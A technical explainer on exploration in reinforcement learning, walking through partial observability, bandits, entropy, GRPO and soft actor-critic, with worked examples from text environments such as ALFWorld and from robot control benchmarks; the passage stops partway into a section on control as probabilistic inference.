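# Exploration and exploitation in language-model agents: applying maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

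## Why agents with partial information and rare rewards must explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so that it collects reward. The agent must repeatedly choose between exploiting, which means taking the action that has brought the best reward so far, and exploring, which means trying another action to find out what reward it brings. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a family of methods that builds exploration into the goal of training by adding a bonus for varied choices to the agent's reward. Researchers first used these methods on simulated robots and games, and have since applied the idea to language-model agents, which are language models that receive information about their surroundings as text and write text that a program carries out as actions.

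Exploration is harder when an agent sees less of its environment and receives reward less often. A household chore in a simulated kitchen shows both difficulties on a small scale.

### A search for an egg

ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text simulation of household tasks. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete run in which a seven-billion-parameter language model is given the task "heat some egg and put it in countertop". The opening text places the agent in the middle of a kitchen and lists 36 places where objects may be, including nine cabinets, thirteen drawers, two countertops, a fridge and a microwave. No egg is in sight. The model goes to the fridge, opens it and finds no egg. It finds none on countertop 1 either, then goes to countertop 2 and finds three. It takes one, goes to the microwave,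 opens it, heats the egg, returns to countertop 1 and puts the egg down. The run takes ten commands, and the model receives a reward only for the tenth.

The text returned after each command is an observation. The state is the full arrangement of the kitchen, including the contents of every closed drawer, and the agent never sees all of it. Shridhar and colleagues store the state as a list of logical facts (the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed), and an action such as opening the microwave replaces one fact with another. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the attempt. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a probability distribution, it uses to pick the next action from what it has seen.

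The policy needs the history because the current observation leaves out too much. At countertop 1, the agent sees an apple, a lettuce and some cutlery, but nothing about the fridge. If it chose by that text alone, it could keep going back to the fridge. At this point in the run that Feng and colleagues print, the model first suggests checking the fridge again in its written reasoning, then settles on countertop 2. Their prompts contain only the last two observations and actions, so they no longer include the contents of a drawer opened six steps earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) calls a fixed window like this the simplest answer to partial observability and notes that it cannot capture long-range dependencies.

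The return is the sum of the rewards in an attempt, usually discounted so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for success, the ten-command run has a return of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. An agent that knew where the eggs were could finish in seven commands and get 0.95⁶, about 0.74. The reward here is sparse, meaning zero at almost every step. An agent that finds the egg, heats it and then runs out of time gets zero, the same as an agent that makes no progress at all.

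Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the formal version in their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. A partially observed Markov decision process consists of:

- a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations Ω;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- an observation rule O(o | s, a), the probability of each observation;
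- the discount factor γ.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. At step t the history is hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the policy assigns each action a probability π(aₜ | hₜ). The policy does not take the state s as input, so the agent must choose its actions from hₜ alone. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the expectation E averages over randomness in the environment and the policy.

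A belief state condenses the history into a probability for each possible hidden state. Suppose the agent gives the egg a 0.4 chance of being in the fridge and 0.2 each for the two countertops and one cabinet. If it opens the fridge and finds no egg, the fridge's probability drops to zero and the other three rise to one third each. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of renormalisation to track objects in ALFWorld. In principle, the best policy depends only on the belief state, though Murphy describes the exact computation as intractable for general problems. Opening the fridge earned no reward and brought the egg no nearer to the microwave, but it was useful because it changed the belief state, which the agent uses to choose where to look next.

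### Bandits

The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest model of the choice between exploring and exploiting. A player has several levers with unknown payoff rates and a limited number of pulls. Each pull changes what the player knows but not the payoff rates. Suppose lever A has paid on six of ten pulls and lever B on one of two. A greedy player, who always takes the best average so far, keeps pulling A as long as its average stays above one half, and may never discover that B pays 80% of the time. An ε-greedy player, who pulls a random lever with some small probability ε, eventually returns to B but also keeps pulling levers that are clearly bad.

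Upper-confidence-bound methods add a bonus to each lever's average payoff and choose the lever with the highest total. The bonus shrinks each time that lever is pulled. In a basic version it is c/√N, where N is the number of times the lever has been pulled and c is a constant. With c = 1, lever A scores 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92 and lever B scores 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21, so the player tries B. Thompson sampling instead keeps a probability distribution over each lever's payoff rate, draws a random value from each distribution, and pulls the lever with the highest draw. After two pulls the distribution for B is wide, so B often has the highest draw. As data come in, the distributions narrow and the player settles on one lever. Murphy shows that this method picks each lever with exactly the probability, given the evidence, that it is the best one.

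Researchers usually evaluate such methods by regret, the expected reward a player loses compared with always pulling the best lever. Both methods come close to the lowest achievable regret in many bandit problems because, unlike ε-greedy, they use epistemic uncertainty to direct exploration. This uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the player learns.

### Exploring between attempts and within one

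A bandit player learns and collects rewards in one continuous run. An agent in training instead makes thousands of separate attempts, called episodes, and it needs to explore for two different reasons.

The training algorithm needs the agent's behaviour to vary across episodes. If the agent goes to the fridge first in every attempt at the egg task, the algorithm has no record of what would have happened if it had gone to the countertop first. Randomness in the policy provides this variation. A single clumsy attempt matters little, because the algorithm learns by comparing attempts.

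Within each episode, the agent has to learn where the eggs are in that particular kitchen, because their location changes between episodes. Variety for its own sake helps little with this. An agent can find the egg with a completely deterministic rule, opening each container in turn and never returning to an empty one, while an agent that picks containers at random keeps reopening ones it has already checked.

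Methods that handle one of these needs can neglect the other. Murphy describes posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to whole episodes. The agent draws one hypothesis about its environment, plans as if it were true until the episode ends, and only then revises its beliefs. An agent that drew the hypothesis "the egg is in the fridge" would plan on it for the entire attempt. Murphy also observes that policies with a memory of past observations typically do not plan to gather information, because they don't represent uncertainty explicitly, although training on many related tasks can teach them to do so.

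In one small case from the original ALFWorld experiments, varying actions within an episode did help. A failed command in ALFWorld returns only "Nothing happens", and a deterministic agent tends to repeat the command. Shridhar and colleagues therefore had their agent respond to a failure by trying its next most probable commands in order until one succeeded. This raised its success rate on test tasks from 19% to 40% in familiar rooms and from 22% to 37% in new ones. The agent varied its behaviour only when it had evidence that its first choice was wrong, rather than acting at random throughout.

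### What blind chance costs

Suppose a task involves ten two-way choices, all of which must be right, and gives a reward only at the end. An agent that flips a fair coin for each choice succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts on average. With twenty choices, the probability is about one in a million. It shrinks exponentially because the agent gets no feedback on individual choices. If the agent instead learned immediately whether each choice was right and could retry the wrong ones, it would need at most twenty tries to get all ten right.

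Random actions chosen independently at each step also tend to cancel each other out. An agent may set out for the far end of a corridor, turn back, and then turn round again. Murphy calls this dithering and mentions a simple remedy, which is to repeat a randomly chosen action for several steps.

Random exploration is many orders of magnitude less likely to succeed when an agent acts in natural language. Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train their agent by reinforcement learning, having it write commands one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They estimated the probability of randomly generating a grammatical and valid ten-token command at 7.02 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The agent made no meaningful progress, so they trained it to imitate a rule-based expert instead.

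A pretrained language model removes most of this obstacle because it starts with nearly all its probability on sensible sentences and some information about where people usually keep eggs. Reinforcement learning on ALFWorld is now routine. *EnvRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a success rate of 72.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after standard training, compared with 4.1% for the same model with a prompt alone. The drawback is that a model that assigns a high probability to eggs being in the fridge will rarely start its search anywhere else, and in the kitchen above, the eggs were not in the fridge.

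### Three text environments

ALFWorld has six types of task. The agent must put an object somewhere, examine it under a lamp, put it somewhere after cleaning, heating or cooling it, or put two objects somewhere. There are 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones. Mainly, the agent doesn't know where things are, and many of them are behind closed doors. Researchers commonly limit an episode to 50 commands.

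ScienceWorld, from Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), sets elementary-school science experiments in a house with ten locations and up to 200 types of object. It simulates heat, simple electrical circuits, chemical mixtures and plant growth. The agent has 25 kinds of action, which combine with the objects into roughly 200,000 commands per step, most of them meaningless. In one of the 30 tasks, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It fetches the fork, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, checks whether the bulb lights, and puts the fork into one of two boxes to record the answer. Here the hidden fact is a property of an object, and the agent has to build an experiment to uncover it. To make reward less sparse, each task also has between 2 and 15 optional subgoals that raise the score.

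WebShop, from Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent types a search query, then clicks through results, product pages and options until it buys something, which ends the episode. It receives a reward only at the purchase. The reward is the fraction of requested attributes, options and price limit that the product satisfies, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for the right type of product. If the request is for waterproof, soft-soled, black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars, a pair that lacks only the soft sole scores 3/4. For training, Feng and colleagues replace this score with 10 for a complete match and 0 for anything else.

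In all three, a program connects the language model to the simulator and assembles a prompt at each step. The ALFWorld prompt that Feng and colleagues use contains the task, the number of steps taken, the recent history, the current observation and a list of currently valid commands, about 35 in their printed example. The model writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and a single command between another, and the program passes only the command to the simulator. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) follows the same protocol and caps each response at 512 tokens. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) labels the two parts "Thought" and "Action", a format that goes back to *ReAct* (2022), and keeps the full episode history in the conversation.

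Systems handle invalid commands in different ways. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens". *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* gives a generic message and lets the model try again. Feng and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the reward in their WebShop training.

The program also sets the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's token probabilities. If two possible next tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.11 at temperature 0.4. Feng and colleagues use a temperature of 1.0 when training on WebShop, to get varied attempts, and 0.4 when evaluating.

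### Entropy and the training methods

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It equals minus the sum of p log p over all options, where p is the probability of each option, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. An agent that is equally likely to go to any of four places has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats. If it goes to the fridge with probability 0.7 and to each of the other three places with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats, about the same as for an even choice among two and a half options. If it always goes to the fridge, the entropy is zero.

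The entropy of a language-model agent's policy depends on what counts as an option. Suppose the model writes one of two different lines of reasoning, with equal probability, and each ends in the command to open the fridge. The entropy over whole responses is log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the entropy over executed actions is zero because both responses have the same effect on the kitchen. Entropy over tokens is a third quantity, which measures how uncertain the choice of each token is.

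The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a distribution p differs from a distribution q, and equals the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero only when the two are identical. From the distribution above that gives the fridge the highest probability to the uniform one, it is 0.45 nats. In the opposite direction it is 0.43 nats, so the order matters. In training, a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the model close to a reference policy, usually the model before training.

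Policy-gradient methods adjust the model's weights directly to increase expected return. After the agent acts, they raise or lower the log-probability of each action it took in proportion to that action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. If going to countertop 2 leads to success more often than the policy's average choice at that point, its advantage is positive and the update makes it more likely.

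Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much one update can change the policy. It maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A), where ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old probability, A is the advantage, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds, which are adjustable. With these bounds, once a good action's probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, raising it further does not increase the objective. To estimate advantages, PPO trains a second network that predicts the expected return, which uses a good deal of memory for large language models.

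Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so in a successful egg run, the pointless trip to the fridge gets as much credit as picking up the egg. Feng and colleagues designed a variant of GRPO to correct this by also comparing different actions the agent took from the same state in different attempts.

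*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* uses a typical current set-up. Training runs for 250 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, with a KL penalty weight of 0.01.

GRPO depends heavily on variety within the group. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. In the example of the ten coin flips, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time. Later in training, repeatedly shifting probability towards whatever has worked can push policy entropy close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. The eight attempts are then almost alike, so comparing them provides little training signal. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning counteracts this by adding an entropy bonus to the reward, with a weight α that sets how much entropy counts relative to the task reward.

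## Soft actor-critic and the maximum-entropy objective

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also credits the agent with the entropy of its policy in every state it visits. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes the objective as

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)))].

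H(π(· | s)) is the entropy of the policy's distribution over executed actions (motor commands, for a robot) in state s, and the entropy coefficient α converts nats of entropy into units of reward. If α is 0.1, an even choice between two actions adds 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, to the reward at that step. If α is zero, the objective is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. The formula uses s because most of the work below concerns robots that can observe their full state. An agent in the ALFWorld kitchen would use its history hₜ instead.

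*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) credits Williams and Peng with the first study of entropy in policy optimisation, in 1991. Later researchers added an entropy bonus to stop policies from becoming deterministic too early in training. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to a different problem, inferring the reward an expert is pursuing from a record of the expert's behaviour. Many policies can explain the same record, and the maximum-entropy principle selects the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the evidence. Soft Q-learning in 2017 and soft actor-critic in 2018 then made the maximum-entropy objective practical for neural networks that control continuous movements.

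### From the objective to a policy

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. The soft Q-value also includes the entropy bonuses that the agent will earn in later states. The soft value V(s) is the most the agent can get from state s onwards, including the bonus for its choice there:

V(s) = max over π of Σₐ π(a | s) (Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)).

To find the maximum, let p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/α)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/α) over all actions. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = α log p(a) + α log Z. Substituting this into the sum above turns it into α log Z − α KL(π ‖ p). The policy affects only the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals p. The best policy is therefore p, and the best value is α log Z:

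V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

The soft value V(s) is a smoothed version of the largest Q-value. As α approaches zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q-value, and the policy approaches always taking the action with that value.

Suppose an agent looking for an egg has three places to try, with Q-values of 1.0 for the fridge, 0.9 for countertop 2 and 0 for a drawer. At α = 0.1, the exponentials of Q/α are e¹⁰, e⁹ and e⁰, or about 22,026, 8,103 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. At α = 1, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16.

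A greedy agent would never try countertop 2, even though its Q-value is only slightly lower and the eggs were there in the kitchen described earlier. At α = 0.1, the agent goes there in about one attempt in four, and the average Q-value of its choices falls only from 1.0 to 0.97. At α = 1, it also goes to the drawer in one attempt in six, and the average falls to 0.80. The ratio between two actions' probabilities is exp(gap/α), where the gap is the difference in their Q-values, so a larger α keeps both actions in use at larger gaps.

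The policy does not account for how uncertain each Q-value is. If the eggs were in the drawer and the estimate of 0 was wrong, the agent with α = 0.1 would look there about once in 30,000 attempts, so this kind of randomness can fail to find hidden rewards. The bonus also treats all actions alike. Entropy over n actions equals log n minus the KL divergence from the policy to a uniform distribution, so the bonus pulls the policy towards uniform choice. ETPO, a later method for language models, replaces this uniform baseline with a reference policy.

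### Counting future entropy

The soft Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected soft value of the next state: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Since V(s′) includes the policy's entropy in s′ and later states, the agent gains by moving towards states where it will have many good options. A simpler entropy bonus, common in PPO, lacks this incentive because it rewards entropy only in the states the agent has visited and calculates Q-values or advantages from the task reward alone.

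The simpler bonus and the full objective can produce different behaviour even when every route earns the same reward. Suppose a left turn leads to a corridor with one way forward, a right turn leads to a room with eight ways forward, and all nine routes end in the same reward. With the simpler bonus, the agent turns left half the time because the two turns have equal Q-values. With the full objective and no discounting, the room's soft value is α log 8 higher than the corridor's, so the agent is eight times as likely to turn right as left and takes each of the nine routes with probability 1/9.

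Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, call this distinction crucial because only the full objective maximises the entropy of whole trajectories. But this is still the entropy of the agent's choices, so an agent could earn the full entropy bonus without seeing anything new by choosing evenly among eight commands that all leave it in the same place.

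### Soft Q-learning

Haarnoja and colleagues introduced soft Q-learning in the 2017 paper. A program can calculate the sum in the soft value directly when there are only a few actions. A robot's motor commands are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral that is hard to compute, and sampling a command from the exact soft policy is also hard. Soft Q-learning estimates the integral from a random sample of commands and chooses actions with a second neural network that turns random noise into commands. Training pushes this network's outputs towards high Q-values and away from each other, so they cover several good commands instead of gathering around one. The temperature α sets how strongly the outputs are pushed apart.

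One claimed benefit of the objective is that an agent keeps several good solutions available until it has reason to prefer one. The 2017 experiments compared soft Q-learning with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a deterministic policy and explores by adding noise to its actions. In the simplest test, a point on a plane started midway between four equally good goals. The soft Q-learning agent learned to go to all four, while the DDPG agent learned to go to only one, selected at random.

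In two harder tests, committing early could be a mistake. A simulated swimming snake earned reward for its speed in either direction, with a larger reward for crossing a finish line ahead of it. Every soft Q-learning run ended with the snake swimming forwards, compared with 80% of DDPG runs. A four-legged robot had to choose between two maze passages that looked identical at first, but one was blocked further on. Every soft Q-learning run succeeded, compared with 60% of DDPG runs. These results show an advantage over a method that commits early, but they don't compare soft Q-learning with methods that use uncertainty to direct exploration.

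Haarnoja and colleagues also found that varied behaviour made a better starting point for new tasks. They trained the four-legged robot to run in any direction, then trained it further in hallways where only one direction worked. It learned faster than a DDPG agent starting from scratch. A robot pretrained with DDPG had learned to run in one arbitrary direction and adapted poorly.

### How soft actor-critic works

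Soft Q-learning works only as well as its sampling network matches the soft policy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, avoided this by training a simpler policy network, the actor, alongside a network that estimates its soft Q-values, the critic. In its later form, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. **Collect experience.** The agent samples an action from its policy and carries it out. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million such records.
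2. **Update the critic.** The algorithm draws 256 records at random. For each, it samples an action a′ for the next state from the current policy and calculates a target, y = r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)). It then adjusts the critic to bring Q(s, a) closer to y.
3. **Update the actor.** For the states in those records, the algorithm samples actions from the policy and adjusts the policy to reduce the average of α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a). This moves the policy towards the soft policy, exp(Q/α)/Z, by reducing the KL divergence between them. The algorithm never needs to calculate Z, because Z does not depend on the policy.

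Soft actor-critic adds an entropy term, −α log π, to the next action's Q-value when it computes the critic's target. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, α is 0.2, and the next action has a Q-value of 1.0 and a probability of 0.5. The entropy term is then 0.14, so the target is 0.99 × 1.14, or 1.13. Without entropy, it would be 0.99.

Old records stay useful after the policy has changed, because step 2 takes only the environment's response from them and samples the next action from the current policy. PPO needs new attempts for nearly every update. Soft actor-critic also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because an actor trained to maximize Q-values will otherwise learn to favor actions that the critic overestimates. To keep the targets stable, it calculates them with a slowly changing copy of the critics.

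Haarnoja and colleagues proved that alternating exact versions of steps 2 and 3 converges to the best policy in the designer's chosen family. The proof assumes a finite set of actions and a table of values, so it doesn't extend to neural networks. In their experiments, the family consists of bell curves. The actor outputs a mean and a spread for each motor, and a squashing function keeps the command within its limits. A bell curve has a single peak, so it is poorly suited to an even choice between two very different commands, such as swerving left or right around an obstacle. Soft actor-critic gives up some of soft Q-learning's ability to keep several solutions available in exchange for a simpler way to sample actions.

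### Adjusting α automatically

The first version of soft actor-critic worked well only if the designer scaled the rewards to suit the task. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by ten. Haarnoja and colleagues multiplied rewards by 5 on four of their six tasks, and by 10 and 20 on the two humanoid tasks. On a four-legged running task, they found that small rewards left the policy nearly uniform, so it failed to exploit what it had learned. Large rewards made the policy learn quickly at first, then become nearly deterministic and get stuck. An α that works early in training may also be wrong later, because rewards tend to grow as the agent improves.

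*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) lets the designer set a target entropy instead. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its policy's average entropy at or above the target, H̄. The algorithm treats α as the weight on this constraint, or its Lagrange multiplier. After each actor update, it adjusts α to reduce α(H − H̄), where H is the policy's current average entropy, so α falls when H is above the target and rises when H is below it.

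The constraint applies to entropy averaged over states, so the policy can stay nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and vary more elsewhere. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for a robot with six motors. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because it is calculated from probability densities, which can exceed one. For a motor command between −1 and 1, an entropy of −1 nat corresponds to choosing evenly within a band covering about 18% of the range.

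### Benchmarks and robots in 2018

Haarnoja and colleagues tested soft actor-critic on six simulated movement tasks, from a one-legged hopper with three action dimensions to a humanoid with 21. They compared it with DDPG, PPO, soft Q-learning and TD3, an improved version of DDPG, using five training runs per method. Soft actor-critic performed about as well as the other methods on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones it learned faster and reached higher returns by a large margin. DDPG made no progress on the four-legged "Ant" or either humanoid task. Soft Q-learning learned all six tasks, but more slowly and with worse final results. The version of soft actor-critic with automatically tuned α also worked well on all six.

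These results don't separate the effect of entropy from the rest of the algorithm. In the first 2018 paper, Haarnoja and colleagues also trained a deterministic variant without entropy terms. The variant's results varied widely from run to run on the 21-dimensional humanoid, where soft actor-critic was consistent, but it performed about as well as soft actor-critic on the other five tasks. The variant also lacked the original algorithm's separate value network and updated its targets differently, so entropy may not explain all of the difference even on the humanoid.

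Haarnoja and colleagues trained soft actor-critic with randomly sampled actions. When they tested the trained agent, they used the mean action instead, which generally gave a higher return. They therefore used randomness to help the agent learn and removed it after training.

In the second 2018 paper, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot, Minitaur, to walk in about two hours of real time, or 160,000 steps. Because of delays and ground contacts, the latest sensor readings did not fully determine what would happen next, so they gave the policy the current and previous five observations and actions. They trained the robot only on flat ground, but it could also walk up and down a slope, push through a pile of wooden blocks and step down stairs. They attributed this robustness to maximizing entropy, but did not report the same test for a robot trained without it.

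They also trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve. Training took 20 hours from camera images. It took three hours when the hand was given the valve's position directly, compared with 7.4 hours for PPO in an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

### Smoother optimisation

A second claimed benefit is that entropy makes the objective easier to optimise. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser reward in another. They calculated the gradient of the expected return exactly instead of estimating it from attempts, but about 25% of random starting policies still ended at the lesser reward. When they added an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it, none did. The bonus must have helped by changing the shape of the objective rather than by collecting better data, because an exact gradient already takes every possible path into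 account. At a policy that heads for the lesser reward, the ordinary objective is almost flat, and none of the small changes they tried improved it, whereas many improved the objective with the bonus.

They then trained simulated robots with policies of different randomness, setting the spread of each policy's actions directly instead of using a bonus. In the Hopper and Walker tasks, more random policies reached final returns two to eight times as high as those of the least random policies. They could also be trained with learning rates up to ten times as large, because the curvature of the objective varied less during training. In the HalfCheetah task, randomness had almost no effect on curvature or final return. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on the environment, and they note that they would have reached a different conclusion if they had tested only Hopper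 and Walker.

### Robustness

The third claimed benefit is robustness to changes in the environment after training. A policy that knows several routes to a goal can still succeed sometimes when one of them is blocked. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) formalised this intuition in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, using an adversary who sees the policy and can alter the rewards by a limited amount. The adversary can easily hurt an agent that always takes the same action by targeting that action. They proved that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward over a particular set of altered reward functions. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives a converse result: for any set of reward functions, there is a single reward whose maximum-entropy policy is the robust one. However, finding that reward requires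 solving the robust problem first.

The guarantee is weaker for changes in how the environment responds to actions. To be robust for a reward r, the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward, which depends on log r and on how random the environment is in each state. Calculating this reward generally requires a good model of the environment. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the guarantee does not cover the reward function the agent trained on.

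Their experiments compared soft actor-critic with TD3. In one task, a robot arm had to push a puck to a goal, and they added an obstacle after training. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the standard policy almost always hit it. In another task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither worked beyond that. When they knocked the puck aside mid-attempt, only the policy with the largest α could handle large displacements.

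Eysenbach and Levine also showed that adding random noise to a standard policy does not give the same benefit. In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start, the maximum-entropy policy had low entropy while passing those regions and higher entropy afterwards, and it often avoided an obstacle added later in the path. A standard policy with constant noise also got past the obstacle sometimes, but it entered the penalized regions on the way.

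### Whether the critic should include entropy

Soft actor-critic uses entropy in two places. An entropy term in the actor update keeps the policy from narrowing too quickly, and another in the critic's target adds future entropy to the value of an action. The critic's term distinguishes the full objective from a bonus on the current step. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, tested whether that term helps. Across a large set of experiments, keeping entropy only in the actor update gave comparable or better performance and robustness.

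Yu and colleagues also identified tasks with a definite end in which including entropy in the critic is harmful. Each extra step brings another entropy bonus, so the agent can gain by delaying the end. With α = 0.2, an average entropy of 1 nat and γ = 0.99, the discounted bonuses in an endless episode total 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, far more than a single success reward of 1. If the average entropy is negative, as with the automatic targets above, each extra step lowers the return, and the agent can gain by ending the episode early. They recommend either removing entropy from the critic or shifting the bonus so that it averages zero.

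### Where the objective hurts control

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that future entropy can make an agent prefer a worse action even after it has learned everything about its environment. In their smallest example, actions are numbers between −1 and 1. The first action leads to a good state if it is negative and to a bad state otherwise. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and then choose an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

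With α = 1, the soft value of the good state is log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰), or about −0.61, because the narrow range of safe actions allows very little entropy. In the bad state the agent can act completely at random, and the soft value is log(2 × e⁻¹), or about −0.31. The exact soft policy therefore enters the bad state about 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse because it centred its bell curve on the wrong half of the range. Almost every attempt ended with the reward of −1, whereas PPO learned the right action.

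In this example, any α below about 0.87 would make the good state more valuable again. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that for any positive α, some rewards recreate the trap. They also prove that adding states to any environment with continuous actions can give the maximum-entropy policy any behaviour at a chosen state while leaving the policy with the highest return unchanged. This can make the maximum-entropy policy the worst possible one. The theorem shows that no general guarantee can rule out such failures, but it does not establish how often they occur in practice.

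Zhang and colleagues tested for the effect on six control tasks, comparing soft actor-critic with PPO without an entropy bonus. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO on three tasks that demand precise control: steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor along a path and making a small four-legged robot walk. Soft actor-critic learned quickly with a simplified quadrotor that had fewer controls, but failed every time when it had to set all four rotor speeds.

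In one state of the driving task, the vehicle was about to leave the track and needed to brake and steer back. A second critic, trained without entropy terms on the same replay data, gave high values only to a small region of actions that did this. The soft critic gave higher values to actions that took the vehicle further off course, into states where the policy was more random. The agent had therefore already collected the data it needed to find the right action, but the entropy term kept the soft critic from identifying it.

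They then changed the algorithm to use the ordinary critic wherever the two disagreed strongly. The table gives the mean returns that Zhang and colleagues report; higher is better.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| Soft actor-critic, switching critics | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |
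| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 | −6,083 | 2,998 |
| Soft Q-learning, switching critics | −2,078 | −4,499 | 3,116 |

Switching critics improved both algorithms on the vehicle and the quadrotor, although the vehicle results varied widely between runs. Adjusting α automatically helped on the vehicle but hurt on the quadrotor, and it did not outperform PPO on any of the three precise tasks. This method sets one α for all states, so it can't remove the entropy bonus only where precision matters. Zhang and colleagues present the switching method as a test of their explanation, because comparing two critics in every state becomes impractical with many action dimensions.

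Errors on the vehicle and quadrotor are hard to undo, so random actions are risky. The text environments also differ in how easily an agent can recover from an error. An ALFWorld agent can leave an empty drawer and keep looking, but a WebShop agent that buys the wrong product ends its episode.

On the other three tasks, soft actor-critic clearly outperformed PPO. In one, a wall stood between the agent and its goal. The agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal, lost 200 for hitting the wall and gained 500 for reaching the goal. PPO moved up to the wall and stayed there. As its policy became less random, it stopped trying the larger moves that would have taken it around the wall. Soft actor-critic kept trying them and reached the goal.

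## Where policy randomness fails to find hidden rewards

Soft actor-critic got round the wall because random actions produced the right moves often enough. Randomness helps much less when reaching the reward requires an action that looks poor until the agent tries it, or a long sequence of moves that must all be right. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) traced this weakness to an argument that researchers often give for maximum-entropy methods.

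### Control as probabilistic inference

The argument treats choosing actions as inferring which actions an agent probably took, given that it acted optimally. Suppose each course of action is "optimal" with a probability proportional to exp(R/α), where R is its total reward. If the environment is deterministic and the agent had no prior preference among actions, Bayes' rule gives the soft policy, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). For two routes worth 1 and 0, with α = 1, the probabilities are 73% and 27%.

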